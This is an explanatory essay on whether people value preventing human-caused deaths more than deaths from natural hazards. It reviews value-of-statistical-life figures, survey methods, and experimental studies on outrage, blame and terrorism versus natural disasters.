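# Why people pay more to prevent human-caused deaths than natural ones, and whether they should

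## What does it mean to pay more to prevent one kind of death than another?

The human-cause premium is the ratio of what people pay to prevent one death caused by humans to what they pay to prevent one death from a natural hazard such as an earthquake, storm or flood. A ratio of 1 means they pay the same to prevent either death. Economists have tried to measure the ratio, mostly with surveys. Whether it should differ from 1 is a separate moral question.

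Suppose police expect a bomb to kill ten people at a town's railway station next year unless the town pays for more security. Geologists expect a landslide to kill ten others next year unless the town drains and anchors a hillside. Either measure would work, they cost the same, and the town can afford only one. Should it matter that somebody would have planted the bomb? If the council has no preference between the two measures, its premium on preventing human-caused deaths is 1. If it would prefer to protect the station until the hillside project saved eighteen people instead of ten, its premium is 1.8.

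### Willingness to pay and the value of a statistical life

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for something, in this case a lower risk of death for themselves or others. Nobody in the town knows which ten people would die, so the town is buying a small reduction in risk for everyone who uses the station or lives under the hill.

Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying in a flood next year by 1 in 100,000. Between them they prevent one expected death, and they pay $10 million for it. That sum is the value of a statistical life: willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. The same arithmetic appears in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency. If these people would pay $180 each for an equal cut in their risk of dying in a terrorist attack, the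 value for terrorism is $18 million and the premium is 1.8. (The numbers are invented, though one national US survey did value preventing terrorism deaths almost twice as highly as preventing natural-disaster deaths.)

The name "value of a statistical life" misleads people. EPA stresses that the figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, and has proposed calling it the "value of mortality risk reduction" instead.

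Loomes and Sugden (2022), in *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety*, recall that in the early 1970s the British government measured a major part of the cost of a road death by the output the victim would have gone on to produce, so a retired person's death cost society nothing. The approach that replaced this cruder one starts from people's own preferences about small changes in their chance of dying. Jones-Lee, an economist, built the first formal theory of it. In his simplest model, a person attaches one utility to their wealth if they live and another if they die, and what they will pay for safety depends on the gap between the two.

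The same model can be extended to two causes of death, where L is the utility of surviving, B is the utility of dying in the bombing and S is the utility of dying in the landslide. The value of a small cut in bomb risk is (L − B) divided by the expected utility of an extra dollar. The value of a small cut in landslide risk is (L − S) over the same divisor. The divisor cancels, so the premium is (L − B)/(L − S). Someone who cares only about their own survival, and who judges the odds correctly, should therefore have a premium of 1.8 only if being blown up is 1.8 times as great a loss to them as being buried. That is hard to believe of two quick deaths. A large premium probably reflects something outside the model, such as concern for other people or anger at the bomber, or else an error in the measurement.

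Two US departments now value a statistical life at about $14 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page effective from 20 March 2026, lists $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services' *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) reports a central value of $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. There is no single federal figure, and the White House budget office's 2003 guidance cites academic estimates between $1 million and $10 million but recommends none of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. Agencies also do not always apply a value. In January 2026,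 EPA stopped putting a money value on lives saved from fine particles and ozone, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026).

These figures do not depend on who or what causes the death. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) compared the agencies' numbers and found that they differed because each agency interpreted the research differently, not because any agency tailored its value to the risks it regulates. Under the official American method, the town could decide by tossing a coin. In Europe, *Does the Cause of Death Matter?* (Alberini and Ščasný, 2010) notes that the European Commission's environment directorate recommended a value 50% higher for cancer deaths than for others, although that adjustment has nothing to do with blame.

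### What people say, what governments do, and what they ought to do

People who discuss the premium often conflate three claims: that individuals say they would pay more to prevent human-caused deaths, that governments do spend more to prevent them, and that more ought to be spent. Any of these could be true while the others are false. A government might spend heavily on airport security because voters punish it for attacks but not for floods, even if every one of those voters is privately indifferent between preventing a death from an attack and preventing one from a flood. A whole population could also sincerely want a premium and be wrong to want it.

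Robinson and colleagues observe that people may see terrorism as more dreaded and less controllable than the workplace accidents behind most official values for preventing a death. They suggest that the appropriate value for terrorism rules might therefore be as much as double. Their argument goes straight from evidence about how people feel to a suggestion about what regulators should count.

Jones-Lee defended that step. Loomes and Sugden report that he held that if people are more averse to a risk from nuclear power than to an equal risk from a natural disaster, spending on reactors and on disaster prevention should reflect the difference, because democratic governments should respect what citizens want. He added that the preferences worth respecting are those people would reach with adequate information and careful reflection, which would presumably exclude a hasty answer given a week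 after a bombing.

The philosopher John Broome objected that policy should serve people's interests, and that their preferences are an unreliable guide to those interests. He also raised a problem of consistency. If 100 people each face a 1 in 100 risk of death, or 1,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 risk, one person dies on average, yet the smaller group would demand more compensation in total. Broome thought equal expected outcomes should have equal value. His example was about how widely a risk is spread rather than who causes it, but the same principle implies that ten deaths in the town count equally whatever their cause. Jones-Lee accepted that coherence and democracy can conflict, and he gave priority to democracy.

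"People say they would pay more" is ambiguous. A commuter may answer differently when she thinks about her own safety than when she is asked what her country should do. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), a set of studies for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, calls these the "user" and "citizen" perspectives. Michael Spackman, who reviewed earlier literature in that volume, argued that factors such as the scale of an accident, or whether its victims took the risk voluntarily, may matter to people as citizens but much less as users.

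### How researchers measure the premium

Revealed preference means inferring a value from what people or governments choose or spend. For example, economists compare wages in dangerous and safe jobs, or look at who buys smoke detectors. The method is attractive because these choices involve real money. A standard worry is that workers differ in ways the data do not record, such as their attitude to risk and their skill at avoiding accidents. *Risk guideposts for a safer society* (Viscusi, 2019) describes how Joseph Aldy tried to address this by comparing husbands with their wives, on the theory that couples share such traits. His estimates, $9 million to $13 million, were close to the usual ones, which gives some reassurance about the value of a statistical life in general. But they don't help much in measuring the premium for preventing human-caused deaths, because wage data mostly concern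 accidents at work and offer no clean choice between a bomb and a landslide. Public budgets do cover both hazards, but officials' spending also depends on how likely they think each hazard is, which outsiders cannot infer from the accounts.

Stated preference means inferring a value from answers to survey questions. A researcher can describe the bomb and the landslide exactly and tell respondents the probabilities, but the answers vary only weakly with the size of the benefit. In a British study that Loomes and Sugden recount, 395 people said what they would pay to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000, and then by 4 in 100,000. The first sum should be roughly three times the second, but 45.1% gave the same answer to both questions, and another 37 people offered more for the smaller cut. In an earlier national survey, two ways of wording the question produced values for a statistical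 life of £7.35 million and £280,000, the first more than 25 times the second. In a 2016 survey in the Chinese city of Chengdu, which Viscusi summarises, only 52% of respondents said they would pay anything for a lower risk of death.

Errors like these are much larger than a premium of 1.8. The premium can still be accurate if a person overstates both sums by the same factor, because it is the ratio between them. But a person who names the same respectable sum for any safety measure will show a premium of exactly 1, whatever they think about bombers.

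The risk-risk trade-off does not involve money. People choose between preventing different numbers of deaths from different causes, and the researcher changes the numbers until each person finds the two options equally good. If someone values preventing 10 bomb deaths as much as preventing 18 landslide deaths, their premium is 18/10, or 1.8. The method suits the question because the premium is itself a ratio, but using it to set a budget requires a separate money value. The method's main weakness is that people handle small probabilities badly. The British national survey asked whether respondents would rather cut one risk from 2 to 1 in 100,000 or another from 20 to 15 in 100,000. The second cut is five times as large, but 47% of respondents answered wrongly. People apparently respond to the proportion by which a risk falls, so they may favour reducing a rare hazard over a common one for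 reasons unrelated to its cause.

### Which deaths are human-caused?

A human-caused death is one brought about by what people do or culpably fail to do, which covers very different conduct. In the hillside example, somebody might dynamite the slope to bury the houses below. A quarry owner might know that blasting has cracked the slope and keep blasting. An engineer might forget to inspect the drains. A careful crew might set off a slide that no survey could have predicted. Or rain alone might bring the slope down. The same slide kills the same number of people in each case, but culpability (the degree to which someone is to blame) ranges from intent through recklessness and negligence to none.

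Human-caused deaths include both bombings and crashes on icy bends, which most people regard differently, and there is no obvious reason why the premium should be the same for both. A premium for preventing deaths from terrorism rather than earthquakes therefore can't be treated as a premium for preventing human-caused deaths in general.

Deaths at the natural end of the range are also hard to classify. A flood is natural, but if it kills people because a contractor built a levee badly, the deaths are arguably due to negligence. People also choose their exposure to natural hazards. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2006) point out that those who build beachfront homes in a hurricane zone run a much greater risk than those who live inland.

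Blame can also fall on the victim. In one of the British studies, Chilton and colleagues asked people to set priorities among deaths that differed in the number of victims, their age, their suffering beforehand and who was most responsible. Respondents gave clear priority to preventing rail deaths over car deaths, but the rail passengers in the scenarios bore no responsibility for their deaths, while the car drivers were mainly to blame for theirs. After the researchers adjusted statistically for that difference in blame, preventing a rail death was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a car death. Both kinds of death are human-caused, and most of the gap between them seems to have arisen because respondents gave less weight to people who had caused their own deaths, which is different from wanting to stop a murderer.

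### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Before anyone credits a premium to human causation, they need to rule out several other explanations.

The simplest reason a respondent might pay more to prevent a station bombing than a landslide is her own exposure to the risk. Someone who changes trains at the station every morning and never goes near the hill has a selfish reason to prefer stopping the bomb. Beliefs about probability can also matter. If a resident thinks the bomb is twice as likely as the police say, she believes the security project will save twenty people rather than ten, and she will pay double for it even if she values preventing every death equally. The number killed at once may matter as well, since people might give more weight to ten deaths in one morning than to ten landslides that kill one person each. People may also dread a way of dying, feeling fear and horror that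 its probability doesn't explain.

These influences can mask a real premium as well as create the appearance of one. In another of the British studies, Chilton and colleagues put risk-risk questions to 78 people in small groups. The first round showed only each hazard's probability and a neutral label such as "cause C", and the second gave the real names, so the change in answers isolates the effect of dread. People dreaded murder, train accidents, fires in public places and drowning, but felt little or no dread of pedestrian accidents. Since they dreaded drowning as well as murder, dread does not simply depend on whether a human causes the death. The dreaded hazards were also the rarer ones, and people worried less about rare hazards, so the two effects roughly offset each other. The researchers concluded that one value should apply to all the causes they had studied.

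To separate the influences on people's valuations, Alberini and Ščasný ran a survey in Milan that independently varied the cause of death, the size of the risk reduction, the delay before it took effect, its cost, and whether a public programme or a private purchase delivered it. Moving from the lowest to the highest dread raised the value of a statistical life by about €2 million. Public delivery also raised it by about €2 million, so comparing counter-terrorism, which is nearly always a public service, with protection that households buy for themselves can confuse the effect of public delivery with that of the cause of death. After the researchers allowed for these factors, the label "cancer" still added almost €1 million and the label "road accident" subtracted about the same amount.

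Dread is the hardest of these to deal with because it is unclear whether researchers should remove it. If a bombing is frightening because somebody planned it, then removing dread also removes part of the effect of human causation. But natural deaths can be horrible too, so if researchers leave dread in, they may mistake the effect of a horrible death for the effect of human causation. One way around this is to keep the harm identical and change only its stated cause.

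## Do people pay more when only the cause is changed, and why?

In 1993, Kahneman, Ritov, Jacowitz and Grant published an experiment in which people offered more money to save seabirds from oil spills than from a new epidemic disease. They used the term "outrage effect" for people's willingness to pay more to prevent or repair a harm when humans caused it than when nature did.

Each respondent in that experiment saw both human and natural causes, so they could notice the contrast and conclude it was supposed to matter. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, ran a partial replication that showed the two versions to different people. The effect remained but seemed smaller.

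### Dolphins, farm workers and Australian mammals

In the summer of 1991, Kahneman and Ritov recruited 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, and paid them $2 each to fill in a questionnaire. The 786 visitors who answered questions about money read nine to eleven headlines about public problems, each followed by a one-sentence remedy. They imagined seeing each remedy on a state income tax form as an option for a voluntary, tax-deductible contribution, and said how much, if anything, they would give.

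Three of the problems had one version with a natural cause and one with a human cause. Just over 100 visitors answered a typical question. The researchers counted any answer above $100 as $100 so that a few very large answers would not distort the averages.

| Problem (natural cause / human cause) | Mean contribution | Share who gave anything | Gift relative to the giver's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
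| Skin cancer in farm workers (sun / pesticides) | $11.40 / $12.97 | 51% / 61% | 0.88 / 0.98 |
| Mediterranean dolphins (new virus / pollution) | $6.35 / $18.85 | 44% / 68% | 0.86 / 1.12 |
| Australian mammals (predators / hunters) | $8.35 / $8.49 | 46% / 55% | 0.79 / 0.86 |

Kahneman and Ritov call the effect modest, and most of the difference in dollars comes from the dolphin problem. Visitors gave 2.97 times as much when that problem was described as caused by humans, compared with 1.14 times as much for skin cancer and 1.02 times as much for the mammals. With the three problems weighted equally, the average contribution was $13.44 for human causes and $8.70 for natural ones, a ratio of 1.54. Without the dolphins, the ratio falls to 1.09. Cause explained 1.3% of the variation in contributions, and differences between problems in how much the cause mattered explained 1.7%.

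The effect looks steadier in the other two columns. A human cause raised the share of visitors who gave anything by about 10 percentage points for skin cancer and the mammals and by 24 for the dolphins, and in all three cases those who gave also gave more relative to their own average gift. Multiplying the two columns corrects for one group happening to have more generous people, though only roughly, because a person's average gift depends on which other headlines they read. The resulting ratios are 1.3 for skin cancer, 2.0 for dolphins and 1.3 for mammals. So there was probably some effect on all three problems, but the threefold gap for dolphins exaggerates it. Unfortunately, the psychologist Jonathan Baron uses that gap as his example of the effect in *Thinking About Global Warming*.

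The headlines also changed more than the cause. The proposed remedy for the dolphins was an international fund to save them. A visitor might doubt that a fund could cure wild dolphins of a virus, but money can obviously pay for less pollution, and cleaner water is also good for fish and swimmers. Either reason would justify a bigger gift for the pollution version, even from someone who felt no outrage. In the skin cancer example, the remedy (medical check-ups) is the same for both causes, but a farm worker can wear a hat against the sun and can't do much about what the farm sprays.

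The mammal pair is the best matched. Several species had been nearly wiped out, by hunters in one version and by predators in the other, and the remedy in both was a set of safe breeding areas, which should work about equally well against either threat. This is also the only pair in which the human cause was deliberate killing. If anger at wrongdoers drives contributions, the gap should have been largest here, but the mean gifts differed by 14 cents.

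Other visitors rated how strongly they would support extra government spending on each problem, instead of saying how much they would give. The human versions scored slightly higher on all three problems, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about 50 or 60 people answered each question, so the test could easily have missed a small effect. The result still makes it harder to draw lessons for public budgets, because support for government spending is more relevant to budgets than private donations are.

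### Is a donation a measure of value?

Kahneman and Ritov doubted that the dollar figures measured value in the economist's sense. They thought people treat such questions as appeals from good causes and name a sum that expresses how strongly they feel. People can feel more strongly about part of a problem than about the whole, so they may offer more for the part. Visitors offered an average of $12.80 for research on rising rates of multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. When the headline said that the rise was among young people, they offered $17.35, although those cases are only part of the total.

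The researchers also compared contributions with direct choices. When some visitors had to choose between check-ups for farm workers at risk of skin cancer and the fund for dolphins, 42 chose the check-ups and 16 chose the fund. Among visitors who gave a dollar amount for both, 40 offered more for the dolphins, 33 offered more for the check-ups and 40 offered the same. People will apparently pay more for dolphins than for farm workers, but choose the farm workers when they can help only one.

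Most of the evidence on the outrage effect concerns animals and landscapes. Of the three problems, only skin cancer threatens human lives, and its ratio is between 1.1 and 1.3, depending on the measure. A ratio measured for dolphins may not apply to human lives at all, and any ratio based on donations may shrink or disappear when people have to choose whom to save.

### Seals in the Wadden Sea

A Dutch and American team tested the effect on a more representative sample, a Tilburg University panel of more than 2,000 households that represents the Dutch population. Two of the team's members, Erwin Bulte and Aart de Zeeuw, described the study in *Hoeveel is de zeehond ons waard?* ("How much is the seal worth to us?", 2002), an article in the Dutch economics magazine ESB. Respondents read about the seals of the Wadden Sea, the shallow coastal waters in the north of the Netherlands, and about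 one of three threats to them: a virus, rising sea levels caused by climate change, or drilling for oil and gas. Each respondent then accepted or rejected a single price, between 10 and 120 guilders, for preventing that threat. Because the price varied between respondents, the researchers could estimate the average willingness to pay to prevent each threat.

Respondents would pay 34 guilders (about €15) more to protect the seals from climate change than from the virus, and 68 guilders (about €31) more to protect them from drilling. The researchers chose the threats to be increasingly unjust. Nobody is responsible for the virus, nearly everybody is responsible for climate change, and a small group is responsible for drilling, which it does for money.

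These differences are large, given that the highest price in the questions was 120 guilders, but the same study gives a reason to be careful with the absolute sums. Some respondents were reminded that money spent on seals could not be spent on anything else. Others were told that the results might lead to a new policy and a tax rise. Both messages cut willingness to pay by about 40 guilders, more than the difference between climate change and the virus.

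*The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems* (Bulte, de Zeeuw and colleagues, 2004), the academic version of the study, also tested whether people pay more for human-caused problems because they feel they helped to cause them and ought to put them right. It found the outrage effect but no support for this kind of moral responsibility. The sums in the magazine article fit that result. Almost every Dutch household contributes to climate change by driving and heating, while few decide where to drill, so guilt should have led people to offer the most when the cause was climate change, but they offered the most when it was drilling.

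As in the dolphin experiment, respondents may have had practical reasons for their answers. Drilling might harm much more in the Wadden Sea than its seals, and a government can refuse a drilling permit more easily than it can stop a virus.

In *Do Causes Of Environmental Problems Affect Hicksian Equivalent Surplus?* (Bulte, Gerking and colleagues, 2004), the same team then asked a sample of Dutch respondents how much compensation they would demand, rather than how much they would pay. The cause of the environmental harm made no significant difference to their answers. The "equivalent surplus" of the title is the sum of money that would make a person as well off without the environmental improvement as they would be with it. In standard theory this sum, like willingness to pay, depends only on the outcome.

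If people lost more when drilling killed a seal than when a virus did, they should want more compensation for it. The null result weakly suggests that they value the seal the same either way, and that the extra money they offer in the seal study is for doing something about the drilling. But questions about compensation tend to produce erratic answers, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that there is no difference.

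### Fires, hurricanes and 159 estimates

Bouchet and Daniëls (2021), in *Hangt de niet-gebruikswaarde van biodiversiteitsverlies af van de oorzaak?*, a master's thesis at Hasselt University in Belgium, came closer to separating human causation from intent. They asked 308 people online what they would pay to prevent a fire in the Blue Forest, a wood known for its spring hyacinths, or to restore the forest afterwards. The fire could result from a natural cause, natural climate change, human-made climate change, a human accident or a deliberate human act.

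Willingness to pay did not differ significantly between the causes, but respondents judged the same loss to be more serious when humans caused it. Each of the thesis's ten combinations of cause and remedy had only part of the data, so the thesis could have missed a real difference in payment as large as the one Kahneman and Ritov found. Still, its results show that a person can think a human-caused loss is worse without offering noticeably more money to avoid it.

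Pooling many studies should help with small samples. Nobel, Lizin and colleagues (2020), in *Are biodiversity losses valued differently when they are caused by human activities?*, collected 159 estimates from 62 publications of what people would pay to conserve species and habitats that they do not use themselves. The average was $134 for policies that addressed only human threats, such as farming, fishing and mining, and $16 for policies that addressed only other threats. That eightfold gap means very little by itself, because the studies valued different places in different countries with different methods. After statistical adjustment for those differences, the ratio was between 1.8 and 3.1, depending on the model. (The models work in logarithms, so a coefficient of 1.14 for human threats means that willingness to pay is e^1.14, or about 3.1, times as high.)

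The adjusted figures are also fragile. Only 17 of the estimates concern non-human threats alone, and 15 of those are about hurricanes or disease outbreaks. Two other estimates involve both human and natural threats. The effect was significant at the 1% level when Nobel and colleagues counted those two as human-caused, but not significant at all when they counted them as natural. After they removed eight unusually large estimates, the two versions gave closer results, 2.4 and 2.1, but the plausible range for the first still runs from about 1.1 to 5. The pooled evidence therefore favours some premium for wildlife under human threat, but leaves its size uncertain.

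### Does human-caused harm just feel worse?

Perhaps people judge how bad something is by how it makes them feel, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. An oil company's spill makes them angry in a way that a natural seep does not, and they treat that anger as information about the damage.

*Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) tested this in four experiments. One pair of scenarios, as worded in a later presentation by Siegrist (2018), describes an oil spill that kills more than 1,200 birds. In the human version, a large amount of oil leaks into the sea on an oil platform. In the natural version, the oil comes up through cracks in the sea floor. This pair is better matched than the dolphins because the substance, manner of death and number of victims are the same. People still evaluated the outcome more negatively when humans had caused it.

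Siegrist and Sütterlin report that feelings "fully mediated" the evaluations, meaning that once their statistical model accounted for how people felt about the situation, the cause had no further effect on how bad they thought the outcome was. This fits the affect heuristic but doesn't prove it. Someone who believes a negligent spill is morally worse will feel worse about it for that reason, and the statistics would look the same. Asking people how they feel about 1,200 dead birds and then how bad the deaths are may also come close to asking the same question twice.

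They also found that people given identical risk information about nuclear and solar power evaluated nuclear power more negatively, which is harder to explain by moral belief. People's existing feelings about the technology influenced how they interpreted new facts about it. If something similar happens with terrorism, people shown equal risks from a bomb and a landslide may not believe the risks are equal.

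### Does intent make the harm look bigger?

Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske proposed that people exaggerate intentional harms because they are motivated to blame. In experiments published in 2013, people judged intentional harms to be worse than identical unintentional ones. They also gave higher monetary estimates of the damage, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. In 2015, Ames and Fiske measured the motive more directly. People who had read about an intentional harm were more inclined to choose blaming and punishing over other appealing tasks than people who had read about an unintentional one.

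This explanation involves a mistake of fact, unlike outrage held as a considered value. Someone who thinks a bomb does more damage than a landslide with the same consequences will pay too much by their own standards. Some of the premium for human-caused harm may therefore come from misjudging the amount of damage. Researchers could reduce this error by stating the damage clearly, but that would not remove the whole effect, because readers of the oil-spill scenarios knew the number of dead birds was the same.

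Intent also cannot explain all the results of the payment studies. Polluters do not usually mean to kill dolphins, and drillers do not mean to kill seals. Hunters do mean to kill, yet contributions for mammals barely changed when hunting was the cause. Recklessness or greed may be enough to provoke people, or pollution may have been a more familiar worry to Californian museum visitors than hunting in Australia.

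### Do people simply prefer nature?

Perhaps people think well of nature and forgive the harms it causes more readily than those people cause. Baron describes a rule of thumb, "natural is good", and thinks it is often reasonable. Natural selection has given living systems some stability, which human interference can upset. Human-caused harms are also generally easier to control than natural ones. But the rule is crude, and people can keep applying it after being told exactly how bad a harm is and what it would cost to stop.

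Baron tested this idea against others in an online experiment with 76 people. They considered scenarios in which global warming would shrink some countries' economies by 10% in 50 years, and said what share of their economies rich countries should give up now to limit the damage. He varied who suffered and whether the warming was natural or came from human activity in particular countries. The table gives the average answers, in per cent, by who suffers and who is responsible, with a range where he used several scenarios of one kind.

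| Who suffers | Nature | Other countries | Rich countries including the respondent's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor countries | 4.51 | 4.02 to 4.53 | 5.61 |
| Rich countries, but not the respondent's own | 4.21 | 4.16 to 4.57 | 5.29 |
| Rich countries including the respondent's own | 5.74 | 5.11 to 5.12 | 6.26 |

Respondents wanted to sacrifice more for human-caused warming than for natural warming only when their own country had helped to cause it. When other countries had caused the warming, respondents wanted to sacrifice about as much as they did for natural warming, though somewhat more for natural warming if their own country was among the victims. The figures for nature are therefore not the lowest in every row, though they should be if people simply minded natural harm less. These are raw averages from a small group of mostly female volunteers, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but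 the figures in the last column are higher whoever suffers.

That looks like an effect of responsibility, which the seal study did not find. But the Dutch respondents said what they would pay themselves, while Baron's respondents said what rich countries should pay, which invites a judgment about who owes what. His scenarios also have no obvious villain, whereas a company that drills among seals for profit is easy to resent. People may respond to guilt in one setting and to anger in another, and an experiment that compares "human" with "natural" causes in general will mix the two.

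### Who should pay, and does it deter anyone?

Baron also suggests that the supposed preference for nature may come from a belief that whoever makes a mess should clean it up. In an earlier study he describes, people wanted companies to clean up their own hazardous waste even when it threatened nobody. They preferred this to spending the same money on much more dangerous waste left by a company that no longer existed. He thinks people may extend the principle to harms done by others, as if everyone were responsible for everyone else.

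People may want to spend more on human-caused harms because making polluters pay discourages pollution. Baron and Ritov tested a version of this explanation in 1993, in a study of compensation for injuries such as infertility. Subjects thought the victim should get more money if a drug had caused the injury than if a natural disease had. They still thought so when the drug maker's penalty did not affect the victim's compensation, so that a larger award could not deter the company.

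This result has at least two possible explanations. People may have learned that it is useful to treat human-caused harm more severely, and kept the habit where it has no use. Or they may believe that someone injured by a company is owed more than someone who suffered the same injury from natural causes. The experiment rules out a conscious calculation about deterrence in that case, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

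This result is compatible with the Dutch finding that cause had no effect on compensation, because the two studies asked different questions. The Dutch respondents stated what they would demand for themselves for damage to the environment, while Baron and Ritov's subjects decided what was fair for an injured stranger, where a sense of justice matters more.

### Why do human-caused disasters attract fewer donations?

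After a disaster has happened, the pattern can reverse. In four studies published in 2011, Hanna Zagefka and colleagues found that people were more willing to give money to victims of natural disasters than to victims of human-caused ones. In some of the studies, they varied only the cause of a fictitious disaster. They traced the difference to donors' beliefs that victims of natural disasters were less to blame for their plight and made more effort to help themselves.

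This can easily happen with a famine. A distant donor may see people starving in a drought as unlucky, but if a civil war caused the famine, the donor may vaguely hold the whole country responsible, including people who had no part in the fighting. In the British safety research, respondents similarly put less weight on preventing the deaths of drivers who were mainly to blame for their own crashes. People will pay more to prevent deaths when they blame a third party, and less when they blame the victims.

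Donors may also hold back because they think somebody else should pay. In the museum study, visitors rated accidents involving toxic spills the most important of 37 problems. The spills ranked joint seventh by the size of the gifts from those who gave, but 30th by the share of visitors who gave anything. Kahneman and Ritov suspected that many visitors cared about the spills but refused to contribute because they did not think taxpayers were responsible for solving the problem. AIDS in Africa also drew large gifts and many refusals, so this reaction is not limited to problems caused by companies.

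People therefore have different motives for preventing a harm and for relieving it. Barriers at a town's railway station frustrate a bomber, so residents who are angry with him have a reason to pay more for them, but a fund for the injured does nothing to him. If a negligent railway company caused the harm, a gift to the injured might even spare the company a bill that donors think it should pay. The same anger could then increase spending on safety before an accident and reduce donations after it.

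The evidence for this account is incomplete. In the forest-fire study, Bouchet and Daniëls found no significant difference between what people would pay to prevent the damage and to repair it. But a burnt forest cannot be at fault for the fire, so their comparison leaves out blaming the victims, the factor Zagefka and colleagues found most important. A proper test would take one disaster with human victims, vary who was at fault, and ask some people to pay for prevention and others to pay for relief.

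## What do people pay to prevent human deaths from terrorism, disasters and accidents?

Americans value preventing a death from a terrorist attack almost twice as highly as preventing a death from a natural disaster, and about as highly as preventing a death on the road, according to Vanderbilt Law School's summary of a national survey by the economist Kip Viscusi, who teaches there. The survey, published in 2009, is the most direct test of whether people value human lives differently depending on the threat. People who would give more to protect dolphins from polluters than from a virus might still value human lives equally.

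The comparison with road deaths counts against the view that blame drives the premium. Terrorists mean to kill, while most drivers who cause a fatal crash do not, so on that view people should have valued preventing a terrorism death well above preventing a traffic death.

### How Viscusi compared terrorism with natural disasters

In one series of questions, people chose between two equally expensive policies, one that would prevent some number of terrorism deaths and one that would prevent some number of traffic deaths. Another series compared natural disasters with traffic in the same way, so terrorism and disasters could be compared through traffic deaths. For example, someone who cares equally about preventing 100 terrorism deaths and 100 traffic deaths, and equally about preventing 100 traffic deaths and 160 disaster deaths, has a premium of 1.6 for terrorism over disasters.

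Robinson and colleagues report a sample of 1,108 people. The survey appears to be the one Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2006) describe in *National Survey Evidence on Disasters and Relief*. It ran on a nationally representative internet panel from 11 to 25 April 2006, less than eight months after Hurricane Katrina. Respondents first read that just under 40,000 people died in vehicles each year in the United States, that Katrina had killed over 1,000 people and natural disasters killed over 100 a year on average, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had killed 2,976.

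Viscusi analysed the choices with a random utility model, in which people choose the policy with the higher score. A policy's score is the number of deaths it prevents multiplied by a weight for that kind of death, plus a random term for other influences on the choice. If two policies score V₁ and V₂ before the random term is added, the probability that a person picks the first is e^V₁/(e^V₁ + e^V₂). Viscusi estimated the weights that best fitted people's choices. Dividing one weight by another gives the premium, which is the rate at which people trade one kind of death for the other.

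A table in the study's appendix lists weights of 0.0095 for a traffic death, 0.0094 for a terrorism death and 0.0059 for a disaster death. A terrorism death therefore has 1.59 times the weight of a disaster death (0.0094/0.0059). If one policy would prevent 100 terrorism deaths and another would prevent 100 disaster deaths, these weights imply that about 59% of people would choose the terrorism policy and 41% the disaster policy.

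These weights come from a model with extra terms for people's circumstances and opinions. On their own, they describe somebody who never wears a seatbelt, has never been through a hurricane and opposes government aid for victims of terrorism. Experience of a hurricane adds 0.0022 to the disaster weight, and support for aid adds 0.0025 to the terrorism weight. The premium for terrorism over disasters then depends on who is answering:

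| Respondent's view of aid for terrorism victims | Has not been through a hurricane | Has been through a hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes it | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Supports it | 2.02 | 1.47 |

Viscusi's overall figure of almost two is near the top of this range. The individual ratios are also imprecise. If the errors in the two weights are independent, the standard errors suggest that the true ratio, estimated at 1.59, could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.1.

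Viscusi added the extra terms to check that people's answers made sense. People who wear seatbelts more often should care more about road safety, and their choices suggested that they did, although the evidence was weaker than for the other two terms. He also tested whether each person's choices were consistent.

The survey provides fairly strong evidence against some of the obvious selfish explanations. The premium for terrorism over disasters remained after a statistical adjustment for people's beliefs about their own risk. Even respondents who faced little risk from terrorism valued preventing terrorism deaths much more than preventing disaster deaths.

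Researchers have a harder time controlling what respondents imagine. Robinson and colleagues point out that the questions about terrorism began with the death toll from September 11, and they doubt that the results would be the same if the survey had described a wider range of attacks. A respondent who pictures the twin towers may want to prevent years of fear and grounded aircraft as well as the deaths. Part of the premium would then be for preventing this indirect harm.

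### A premium on terrorism or a discount on disasters?

A ratio of almost two between terrorism and disasters could reflect a premium for terrorism or a discount for disasters. If a traffic death has a weight of 1, a terrorism death has a weight of 0.99 and a natural disaster death 0.62. Compared with traffic deaths, then, people put no premium on preventing terrorism deaths but discounted disaster deaths by 38%.

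Viscusi gives several reasons why people might pay more to prevent deaths from terrorism than from natural disasters. According to Vanderbilt Law School, he thinks that sympathy for disaster victims is limited by how far people identify with them and by a perception that the victims have created "a situation of moral hazard". Moral hazard means taking more risk because somebody else will cover the loss, as when a family builds on an exposed beach expecting the government to rebuild the house after a storm. Viscusi also mentions the dread of terrorism and the fact that people can't do much to avoid it.

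Answers about disaster relief support the moral hazard explanation. Viscusi and Zeckhauser found that four-fifths of respondents favoured government relief for disaster victims, but only one-third favoured it for victims in high-risk areas. The hurricane term in Viscusi's model supports the part about identification. People who had been through a hurricane gave disaster deaths 37% more weight than people who had not, which cuts the premium for terrorism substantially. (Self-interest would have the same effect, since most of these people presumably still live where hurricanes strike.)

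Friedman (2014), in *Divergent Reactions to Risk*, argues for a similar view from a survey of 3,000 Americans. He thinks Americans' priorities among risks reflect judgments about which victims deserve protection and where government ought to intervene. On his account, voters who favour counterterrorism over traffic safety are not confused about the numbers, because hardly anyone believes terrorists kill more Americans than motorists do.

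A voter might prefer protecting a town's railway station from a bomb to protecting houses on its outskirts from a landslide because passengers have to catch their trains, while the people under the hill could have bought houses elsewhere. That reason has nothing to do with the bomber. If the landslide threatened a school instead, the voter's preference might disappear.

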